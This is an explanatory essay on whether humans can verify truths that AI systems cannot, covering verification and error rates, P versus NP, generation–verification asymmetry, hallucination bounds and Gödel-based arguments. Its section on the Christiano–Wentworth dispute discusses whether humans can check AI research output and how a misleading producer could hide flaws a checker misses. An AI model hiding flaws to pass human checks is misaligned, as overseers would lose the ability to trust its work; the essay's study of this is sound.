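# Can humans verify truths about the world that AI systems cannot?

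## What it means to say that AI cannot verify what humans can

A common view holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may produce true statements but can never establish truth as well as humans do. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have defended versions of this view on quite different grounds, and some of their arguments are decades older than today's chatbots. The versions also differ in what they claim. One person who says that AI cannot verify what humans can may mean only that a chatbot cannot see, which a camera would fix. Another may mean that no machine, whatever its senses, could ever understand why a certain mathematical statement is true. That would be a limit no engineering could remove.

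### Finding out whether a claim is true

To verify a claim is to establish whether it is true by a procedure whose result depends on whether it is true. For example, a person can verify that it is raining by looking out of the window, because rain and dry weather look different. A claim can be true even if nobody can verify it. *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin that nobody looks at after it lands. The coin may show heads, though nobody can tell.

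Believing a claim is not enough to verify it, even when the belief is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes William, who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails, and it does. He would have been just as sure if the coin had been about to land heads. Having good reasons for a true belief is not always enough either. In the entry's version of a case from Bertrand Russell, a person reads noon off a clock at noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours before. The person had every reason to trust the clock, but its hands would have pointed to twelve at any hour. The philosopher Robert Nozick drew from cases like this a condition on knowledge called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not believe the claim if it were false. The definition of verification applies much the same test to the procedure.

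Proof is only one way to verify a claim. It derives the claim from stated premises by steps that a reader can check. This suits mathematics, but a proof about what is in a cupboard needs premises that somebody got by looking.

Repeating a true report is also different from verifying it. A pupil who says that Vienna is the capital of Austria is right, and may well know it, but probably hasn't checked. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker's word can justify a belief by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) uses "reductionists" for those who deny that testimony is an independent source of authority and "anti-reductionists" for their opponents. On either view, we can normally rely on the pupil's answer only because somebody else found out what the capital was. Adults learned most of what they would claim to know, including their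 own date of birth, from other people.

This definition is deliberately minimal, and some writers would want more. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that humans come to know a truth because they can justify the reasoning that led them to it, and that a system that is merely reliable at producing correct results lacks this capacity. This is a serious position about knowledge, but using it to define verification would settle the question by definition, because a machine that got every answer right, and would have answered differently if the facts had been different, would still count as having verified nothing.

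### Error rates in place of certainty

If verification required certainty, humans could not verify anything about the physical world either. Carnap (1936), in *Testability and Meaning*, argued this first for scientific laws. A law covers infinitely many instances and observers can check only finitely many, so no number of successes establishes it conclusively. He then argued the same for the sentence "There is a white sheet of paper on this table." It implies endless predictions about what further looking, touching and chemical testing would show, and any of them might fail. Observers stop testing when they have enough evidence for practical purposes. Carnap concluded that people can only confirm such sentences more and more, and that accepting one always involves deciding how much confirmation is enough, even when the evidence is so strong that the decision is a formality.

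Carnap therefore gave up the word "verification" for empirical claims. People still use it in ordinary speech and in the debate about AI, but in a weaker sense that comes in degrees. The degree depends on how often a procedure rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones. Russell's stopped clock always shows noon, so it never rejects a true claim that it is noon, but it accepts every false one. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this second kind of error. In *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (2025), she argues that data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were.

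AI systems make mistakes, but this does not show that they cannot verify claims, because humans make mistakes too and by that standard nobody could verify anything. This is an instance of the same-limit reply, the objection that a limit alleged for AI also applies to humans and so does not distinguish them from AI. High accuracy does not show that a system can verify claims, either. If one patient in a thousand has a certain disease, a program that answers "no" every time is right in 99.9 per cent of cases, even though its answer never depends on the patient.

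### Which humans, which machines, which kind of limit

In its strongest form, the thesis is that humans can verify some claims that no AI system could, however it was built or equipped. Even if every AI system has some claim it cannot verify, there may be no single claim that all of them cannot verify. In the same way, every library could lack some book even if each book were held by at least one library.

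"Humans" may mean one person with unaided senses, an expert, or science as a whole with its instruments and records. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond human level, uses two very different human standards. It defines human-level AI as roughly matching the median individual on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. It limits those experts to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve, which keeps moving the human standard. Without a cut-off, humans could match any AI by building it and then asking it. Similarly, a test of verification that gives the human a telescope, a laboratory and a computer, but gives the AI only a keyboard, mostly measures the difference in equipment.

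"AI" can also mean many things, but much of the current debate concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numerical weights, that developers train to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe this as a random walk from token to token, and stress that nothing in the walk itself separates a true continuation from a false one. That is a fair description of how the software picks tokens, but training shapes the probabilities, and some of that training goes beyond imitating text. The *International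 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a later stage in which developers reward outputs that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, outputs that pass a check for correctness.

People usually use a model as part of a larger system. The same report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that adds web access, a chat interface and other components. Tool use is a model's ability to call on outside resources such as search, code, instruments or robots. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model as new input. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think such additions make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". Broader systems include laboratories in which an AI system chooses experiments and robots perform them. The broadest category is any machine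 that anyone might ever build, which may work on entirely different principles from language models.

Only an argument about that last and widest class can support a general limit. An argument that depends on how language models work supports at most an architectural limit, which applies to one kind of AI system but may not apply to another. Other limits reflect present practice, such as when nobody has connected the sensor or the law does not let a machine order the test.

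### Closed truths and overall superiority

The claim that some truths are closed to AI neither implies nor follows from the claim that AI cannot exceed humans overall, though people often confuse the two. Suppose that, out of a thousand claims, people can verify six hundred and a machine can verify nine hundred, but the hundred it cannot verify include ten that people can. Those ten truths are closed to the machine, but it still exceeds people overall. Now suppose instead that the machine can verify exactly the same six hundred claims as people but makes slightly more errors on each. No truth that people can verify is closed to it, but it does not outperform them on any claim.

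Real systems may well look like the first case. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. They warn that a system can fail an easy task and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that excelling at one kind of task does not show general intelligence. They also argue that combining these results into one overall score requires arbitrary choices about how much each task counts. If they are right, "AI cannot exceed humans overall" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to weight the tasks. The claim about closed truths needs no weights, and a single well-defended example would establish it.

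### Four claims

The first example is the claim that there is milk in this fridge, which resembles Carnap's example of the sheet of paper. A person opens the door, looks, perhaps sniffs, and could run a chemical test but does not bother. A bare language model can generate the claim that most fridges contain milk, but its answer would be the same whether or not this one did, so it has verified nothing. A person in another city with no view of the kitchen cannot verify the claim either. If the system has a camera and a suitable sensor, or a robot arm to open the carton, its answer can depend on what is in the fridge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that images and sound reach a model only in processed form, without bodily exploration. That may matter for understanding, but it does not show that the answer would be the same if the milk were gone.

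The second claim is that a certain number, three hundred digits long, is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it. Observation can't settle this, and no human can check it unaided in a reasonable time, so mathematicians run a program. One standard method, the Miller–Rabin test, performs a calculation with a randomly chosen number in each round, and a number that is not prime passes each round with a probability of at most one quarter. The chance that it passes forty rounds is below one in 10<sup>24</sup>. Other methods yield a full proof. A language model that answers at once is mostly guessing, though it can rule out a number that ends in 4. A model that can run code uses the same test as the mathematician, with the same error rate, so any limit here applies to both models and humans when they work without tools.

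No individual can see that a drug lowers blood pressure, because blood pressure drifts and patients who expect to improve often do. Researchers therefore randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, keep everyone from knowing who received which, and compare the readings. Suppose such trials give positive results for 90% of drugs that work and 5% of drugs that don't, and that 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work. Then 90 working drugs and 45 useless ones will test positive, so a third of the positive results are false. If those 135 drugs are tested in a second independent trial, 81 working drugs and about two useless ones will test positive again, which illustrates Carnap's gradual confirmation. The verifier is an institution with patients, nurses, statisticians and money. A language model that states the result is repeating a report, and so is the family doctor who prescribes the pill.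 An AI system with the trial's data could redo the analysis, but it would need staff, volunteers and legal permission to run its own trial, and these are limits of present practice.

"I am in pain" differs from the other examples because the sufferer seems to need no instrument or evidence, and feeling a pain may not be a procedure at all. Everybody else, including doctors, has to rely on words, behaviour and measurements, which an AI system can use too. So the example separates one person from all other observers, human or artificial. Whether it also reveals a truth that only humans can reach depends on what first-person knowledge is.

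### From a hunch to an argument

Many people who doubt that machines can match human judgement have no particular claim in mind about what AI cannot verify. Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for forecasting and decision analysis, observed in 2025 that people often appeal to a human "secret sauce", some quality that no machine could reproduce, but that hardly anyone argues for it rigorously. Gooen's examples include the claims that AI cannot handle deep uncertainty, that it can answer questions but not come up with them, and that it cannot generalise moral claims as people do. Gooen was writing about strategic judgement, as an advocate of automating it, and was giving an impression rather than survey results. Still, such assertions cannot be tested until someone specifies which claims are out of reach, for which machines, and why.

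Arguments that AI cannot verify what humans can fall into five groups. One uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 and later impossibility proofs to conclude that human minds can establish truths that no rule-following machine can. Another, made by Quattrociocchi and colleagues among others, is that AI has no contact with the world and deals only in traces of it, chiefly text. The argument from training is that a system that learned from human judgement cannot surpass it. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* makes a closely related claim, tying the standing of a model's output to the standing of its data. The circularity argument is that models that check their own work, or one another's, share the faults they are supposed to catch. The argument from experience concerns truths about pain, beauty or right conduct, where a human response seems to be the only way to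 learn the truth, or even part of what makes it true.

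## Verifying a truth and producing one

The abilities to produce truths and to establish them can exist separately, but they are not independent enough to support the view that AI can produce truths but never establish them. Let R(x, y) mean that y is a correct answer to the problem x. Generation starts from x alone and looks for a y that makes R(x, y) true. Verification starts from x and a proposed y and decides whether R(x, y) holds.

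Suppose the problem is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. Someone who tries dividing by the primes in order succeeds at the twenty-third, 83, which gives 97 as the other factor. Checking the pair takes one multiplication: 83 × 97 = 8300 − 249 = 8051. Someone who notices that 8051 is 90² − 7² gets 90 − 7 and 90 + 7 at once. The work of finding the pair therefore depends on the method and on luck, but the check is the same however the solver found it.

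The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the same task with two primes of a thousand digits each, where checking a proposed pair takes a split second and finding it is practically impossible. Checking the pair by school multiplication takes about a million single-digit products. Finding it by trial division would mean trying more than 10<sup>990</sup> primes. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but no published one comes near numbers of that size.

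### Efficient checks, P and NP

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. School multiplication is efficient because doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient procedure can answer. The class NP contains those in which every "yes" has a certificate, a reasonably short piece of evidence that an efficient procedure can check. The number 83 is a certificate that 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90, and a completed grid is a certificate that a sudoku has a solution. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers, and nobody knows of a short piece of evidence that would always show that a very large sudoku has no solution.

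Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. The P versus NP problem is whether NP contains any other problems. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, describe it for lay readers as the question of whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can also quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe that it sometimes cannot, which would mean that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved this. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued on 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem and reports no solution to P versus NP, for which the institute also offers a million dollars.

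In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns two sums over the entries of an n × n table, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in that the determinant gives some of its terms a minus sign. The number of operations needed to compute the determinant grows like a power of n. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least 2<sup>c(log n)<sup>4/3</sup></sup> operations for some constant c, which eventually exceeds every power of n. Both proofs came with versions in the proof assistant Lean, which mechanically checks each step of a formal proof. AI therefore did the difficult work of finding the proofs, and a comparatively simple program could check them.

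The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he then raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent. His confidence had been 97 per cent until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how hard some NP problems are.

P and NP are defined by counting steps, and the count is the same whether a person or a machine takes them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that no algorithm on a classical computer, "even an AI with superhuman capabilities", can break the laws of computational complexity. No one has shown that human mathematicians can break them either. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not give an example of a claim that humans can verify and AI cannot.

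### When checking costs as much, or more

NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show how often checking is easy in general. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard various tasks are to do and to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. The usual way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, is to add them again. Reading someone else's data-processing program closely enough to trust it can also take as long as writing a new one.

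Checking a claim sometimes takes far longer than producing it. A writer can finish an essay in less time than it takes to fact-check every statement in it. Wei's other example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but which would take years to test for benefits to the general population.

The claim that a piece of software has no flaw also belongs in this group. A visitor who sees that a site works has tried only a few pages, whereas "this site has no security hole" is a claim about every input that anyone might send to it. A thousand harmless inputs do not establish that claim, because a single harmful one would refute it.

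The effort of checking also depends on what the checker already has. Wei notes that an answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition math problem, and that good test cases do much the same for code. Somebody still has to work out the key, and the tests catch only the errors they cover. The key saves work because it can be reused for millions of attempts.

That saving matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that pass a check, because the model attempts each task many times. Wei concludes that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to find them, and calls this "verifier's law". The tasks best suited to this training have five properties. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked,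 not just passed or failed. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task of this kind within a few years.

Google's AlphaEvolve, which Wei describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, works on such tasks. One is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side length 1. Checking a proposed arrangement shows whether it fits and how large the outer hexagon is. It does not show that the outer hexagon is the smallest possible, because that is again a claim about every possible arrangement.

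Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of them were easy to check. But as Wei also says, a hard-to-check benchmark would have struggled to become popular, so this record is little evidence of how AI performs on tasks that are hard to check. Even if the law is right, it describes how developers train models now and sets no limit on what an AI system could verify. Where no easy check exists, people also have trouble telling whether their own answers are right.

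### Turning one ability into the other

Anyone with a perfect verifier can in principle also find a correct answer, by trying candidates until one passes, but this is not always practical. Factoring 8051 this way takes at most 88 attempts, since one of its two factors must lie between 2 and 89. For the product of two thousand-digit primes, the same procedure would take longer than the age of the universe.

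Finding a truth by checking candidates also requires a finite list of them. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about what a program does with checking statements that somebody else proposes. They proved that the two tasks are equivalent when the set of possible statements is finite, but not when it is infinite. With infinitely many candidates, a search may continue forever without establishing that there is nothing to find.

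The reverse conversion, from producing answers to checking them, requires each question to have only one right answer. If a system always returns that answer, anyone can check a proposed answer by asking the system and comparing the two. The method fails for proofs, because a proof that differs from the system's own may still be valid. But whether a definite claim is true or false is always a question with only one right answer.

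If no AI system could verify the claims in some class, then no AI system could reliably answer "true" or "false" when other people pick claims from that class. A system whose answers were right, and would have changed if the facts had been different, would be verifying the claims. A limit on verification is therefore also a limit on reliable generation, which is a problem for the view that AI produces truths without being able to establish them.

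A system that cannot verify an answer can still get it right by luck, just as flipping a coin gives the right answer to a true-or-false question half the time. A system can also state truths it could not have checked by repeating what other people have found out, or by choosing its own claims and keeping to safe ones. Anyone who holds the common view has to explain AI's correct answers in some such way, which is harder when the questions are new and somebody else has chosen them. Nobody had a proof of VP ≠ VNP for the models to copy, and an AI system that includes a proof assistant can check such a proof as well as find it.

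Most real checks make mistakes, so the share of passing candidates that are true depends on the candidates as well as the check. The imaginary drug trials described earlier pass 90% of true candidates and reject 95% of false ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are true, 67% of those that pass are true. That share would be 95% if half of the candidates were true, and 15% if only 1% were.

Exhaustive search works for factoring because multiplying two candidate factors always exposes a wrong pair. If only one candidate in a million were true and the check let through one false candidate in twenty, the search would collect tens of thousands of false answers for each true one. A second check would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, which is hard to ensure when models check their own answers.

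### How poor judgement leads to false statements

Kalai and colleagues found a numerical link between judging text and producing it in language models. Their theorem concerns base models, which have been trained only to predict text. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and count "I don't know" as valid.

They then imagine a test. Half of its items are texts drawn from the training data, all of which they assume to be valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to say which items are valid. Any base model can serve as a test-taker, because it gives every text a probability. The rule is to answer "valid" when that probability is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In its simplest form, the theorem says:

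share of errors in what the model generates ≥ 2 × (its error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half of the test, so twice the error rate is the share of errors that the model accepts plus the share of training texts that it rejects. Every error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts cannot exceed the probability that it generates one of them. If the model rejects many training texts, and gives the rejected region about as much total probability as the training data does, it must often generate text from that region. Each text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones total at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the region's probability must belong to errors. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives the region and the total that the training data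 gives it.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a per cent. If the model gets 20% of the test items wrong and δ is close to zero, at least 39% of its responses about birthdays will be false. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues also derive an estimate from the training data alone. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays.

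The bound tells us little unless wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Real training data contains mistakes, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise the error rate further. The bound's most important assumption here is that δ is small. This is a weak form of calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. They argue that training on text prediction pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

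A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model's probabilities are very different from those of the training data, which makes δ large. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that avoids errors in the same way. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and returns "I don't know" when neither can help. They conclude that such falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, are inevitable only for base models. The error rate on the test can also change. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

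Kalai and colleagues argue that models still make things up after further training because of the way people grade them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing earns a better score than abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero, a model should expect to gain points by answering only when its confidence is above 90%.

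The theorem shows that a base model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will produce errors, but not that a model that can tell them apart will produce only valid ones. It does not distinguish humans from AI, because people also cannot pick out the birthday of someone they have never heard of. But people can say they do not know, and the proposed grading would reward models for doing the same.

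### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, disagree about how often, outside mathematics, checking a result is easier than producing it. They care because the answer affects whether people could hand AI safety research to AI systems and judge the results. Christiano thinks checking is much easier in virtually every field of research and development. Scientists can recognise an important paper they could not have written, and physicists can confirm that general relativity explains the observations far more easily than they could have invented the theory. Engineers can test a graphics chip without knowing how to build one.

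Wentworth replies that this intuition comes from problems like those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually finishes. This is easy to do, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Christiano answers that a customer does not have to judge every program, and can send back any that does not obviously halt and ask for another. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler.

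In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth predicts that if he thoroughly researched his chair, keyboard or refrigerator, it would usually turn out to be bad in ways that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. A badly placed screen gives him a sore neck hours later, and it takes some examination to find out why. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such problems. A comment under the post adds that nobody could even write down a formal test, which would be the relation R described above, for which refrigerator is best for a person by their own long-term values.

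Other commenters object that Christiano was comparing the difficulty of checking something with the difficulty of producing it. On this reading, a chair's hidden faults count against his claim only if building a better chair from scratch would be easier than spotting them. That is a fair defence of what Christiano said, but it doesn't show that a buyer can tell whether the chair is good. Wentworth replies that even if most properties are easy to check, people cannot safely delegate the work to an AI system if their survival depends on it having one property that is hard to verify.

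Producers who want to mislead make checking less reliable, because they can look for faults that the checker will miss. In the example with 1,000 candidates, suppose somebody designs the false ones to pass and the check now accepts half of them. Then 90 true and 450 false candidates pass, so only 17% of those that pass are true.

Christiano thinks a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out, though he accepts that an attacker has the advantage of hiding one flaw anywhere while the defender has to search everywhere. If an AI system reports a security hole, people can ask it to demonstrate the attack. He mentions a contest for C programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave, and says laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown where they are. Wentworth doubts that this is good evidence, because flaws that are hard to recognise even when pointed out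 would mostly go unnoticed. He suggests that juries' poor record shows how often ordinary people cannot follow a correct objection, though juries may go wrong for other reasons. Christiano responds that if such flaws were common, there should also be many that take an expert one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and people can look for those.

Both have a point, as the history of the four-colour theorem illustrates. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Once Heawood had pointed it out, others could see it too, as Christiano would expect. But they had missed it even though nobody had tried to deceive them, so the lack of a reported flaw had not shown that the proof was correct.

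A checker can shift some of this burden by accepting only claims that come with a proof simple enough to check. Interactive proofs extend the idea by letting a weak checker question a powerful prover that it does not trust. Christiano and Wentworth are mainly concerned with humans checking the work of AI, but an AI checker would also have to consider every input, work out what the customer values and find what a clever opponent had hidden. Whether it would do this better than a person depends on the abilities of each.

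## The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument for a limit on every possible machine starts from two theorems about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving new formulas from old ones. Peano Arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the step from each whole number to the next. A proof in the system is a list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Batzoglou, 2021) stresses that checking such a list takes only simple manipulation of strings of symbols. A computer can do that, and it can also run through all possible proofs and print every theorem of the system.

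A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only true statements. An inconsistent system is useless because every statement follows from a contradiction, so the system proves everything.

### How to build a Gödel sentence

Gödel began by letting numbers stand for formulas and proofs. Batzoglou describes how to encode a list of numbers as a single number using remainders. Dividing 67 by 7 leaves 4, and dividing it by 13 leaves 2, so 67 can stand for the list 4, 2. Once every formula has a number, a proof is a list of numbers, which can also be encoded as a single number. Checking a proof is then a calculation, and "y is the number of a proof of formula x" is a statement of arithmetic.

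The next step produces a sentence about itself. A formula can have a gap in it, such as "… is even". If this formula has the number 52, writing 52 in the gap gives "52 is even". Logicians use the term diagonalisation for putting a formula's own number in its gap. The formula "the result of diagonalising formula number … has no proof in F", where F is some formal system, also has a number, say d. Diagonalising it gives "the result of diagonalising formula number d has no proof in F". This sentence is itself the result of diagonalising formula number d, so it is true exactly when F has no proof of it. It is called the Gödel sentence of F, or G(F). Similar self-reference underlies Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem and a later theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan about AI.

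Suppose that F could prove G(F). The proof would have a number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number belongs to a proof of G(F). F would then have proved both G(F) and its negation. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it holds for every consistent system that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list. Feferman (1995) points out in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* that one needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency to show that F also cannot prove the negation of G(F).

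The second theorem concerns Con(F), the arithmetic statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in F. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough for F to reproduce, so F can prove "if Con(F), then G(F)". If F could also prove Con(F), it could prove G(F), which is impossible for a consistent F. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A stronger system can sometimes prove the consistency of a weaker one. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which proves the consistency of Peano Arithmetic but not its own. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on.

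### Lucas's argument and Penrose's first version

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded from the first theorem that minds are not machines. His argument has four steps:

1. A machine applies definite rules to definite starting information, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
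3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G(F) is true.
4. The human is therefore not that machine.

Lucas thought the same reasoning would defeat any other machine. If somebody adds G(F) to the machine's axioms, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A routine that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help, because the routine is a finite rule, and the machine that includes it also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes the mind is a machine, moves first and has to name a specific machine.

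The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He applied it to the methods of proof that mathematicians share, not to one person's abilities. Replying to critics, Penrose (1996) gives the conclusion of this "bare" argument as "Human mathematicians are not using a knowably sound algorithm" to establish mathematical truth. If they were using one and knew that it was sound, they would know that it was consistent, and therefore that its Gödel sentence was true, which the algorithm could not prove. An algorithm might be sound without anybody being able to know it, but Penrose thought this implausible, because mathematicians accept a step in a proof when they can see why it is right, not because some unfathomable rule produced it.

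### Knowing only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's reasoning shows a human only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G(F) is true, someone must also establish that F is consistent.

Few mathematicians doubt that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Gerhard Gentzen proved that it is, using methods that go beyond it. But a system that could prove everything a human mathematician can would be far more complicated. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, suggests that it might be as complex as the brain, and sees no reason to think that people could tell whether it is consistent just by examining it.

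In the retrospective paper *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) answers that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine. He would ask whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence, G(F). If it would, it is inconsistent and a poor model of a mind. If it would not, it cannot prove at least one statement, so it is consistent, and the human can conclude that G(F) is true.

The logic is correct, but the human has now learned from somebody else that the machine is consistent. A machine given the same information could add it as a premise and derive G(F) in one step. Lucas would say that this was a different machine. Chalmers points out that Gödel's theorem restricts what F can prove from its own resources, and that there is no contradiction in F learning from elsewhere that it is consistent. A fair comparison would give the mechanist's assurance of consistency to both the human and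 the machine, or to neither.

The mechanist may not know the answer either, since no procedure can sort all consistent machines from inconsistent ones. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) discusses a related result by Stanisław Krajewski. Suppose Lucas had a mechanical rule that answered every consistent machine with a statement the machine could not produce. Some machine would then produce exactly the list of Lucas's answers. If the list were consistent, the rule would have to answer this machine with a statement that was not on the list, but all of Lucas's answers are on it. His answers must therefore be inconsistent.

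Lucas can avoid this result only by denying that he follows a mechanical rule, and he does deny it. Critics such as I. J. Good had argued that if Lucas could prove that he would always beat the machine, his proof could be used to design a machine that did the same. Lucas replied that people can grasp Gödel's reasoning and extend it to new cases in a way that no program fully captures. This may be true, but it comes very close to assuming what he set out to prove.

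### Whether humans are consistent

Gödel's theorem sets no limit on what an inconsistent machine can assert, and humans contradict themselves. Turing remarked in 1950 that people make mistakes, and Putnam suggested to Lucas that humans might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that human contradictions are like malfunctions, because people withdraw them when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would be ready to assert anything.

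A machine could also have a rule for suppressing contradictions, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. Lucas dismissed this as arbitrary, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another. He admitted that human reasoning might contain a deep contradiction that nobody had found, as early set theory did, but said people would revise their principles once they discovered it.

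Penrose also treats errors as correctable departures from an ideal, and says his argument concerns what mathematicians can perceive in principle. When one critic, Drew McDermott, cited Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, Penrose answered that the mistake was correctable and that Kempe's work contributed to the proof that succeeded in 1976.

This defence compares the machine with an ideal mathematician who has unlimited time and makes no lasting errors, rather than with a person or even the whole mathematical community. Koellner notes that formal treatments of the argument take the idealisation so far as to assume that the ideal mind knows every truth of elementary logic. Most of those truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

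Real AI systems don't fit the argument's picture of a machine, either. Lucas allowed his machine to make random choices, but only between valid steps. A language model picks its tokens partly at random with no such restriction, and its answers may contradict each other. The statements it may assert are therefore not the theorems of a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't identify a sentence that it could never assert. A critic could idealise the model as Penrose idealises mathematicians, by counting only the statements that survive correction, but someone would then have to show that the corrected system was consistent, which is Putnam's problem again.

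### Gödel's own conclusion

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that the mind might be a machine, though nobody can say which one. Lucas called this position empty, since an unopened black box could just as well contain a little man. But Gödel had left the same possibility open in a 1951 lecture.

Koellner explains Gödel's reasoning with three sets of statements. T contains all the truths of arithmetic, K everything that an ideal human mind could prove, and F the theorems of some machine. K is assumed to contain only truths. If the human mind can prove that everything in F is true, it can also prove Con(F), the statement that F is consistent. Con(F) is not in F, so K and F differ. If the human mind cannot prove that everything in F is true, K and F may be identical. If they are, the mind is a machine that, in Gödel's words, is "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

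Gödel thought he had established that either no machine matches K, or there are truths of arithmetic that no human could ever prove. To see why, suppose some machine matches K. Its theorems are all true, so by the first incompleteness theorem they leave out some true statement of arithmetic. Since K is the same set, no human could prove that statement. No human could prove its negation either, because the negation is false.

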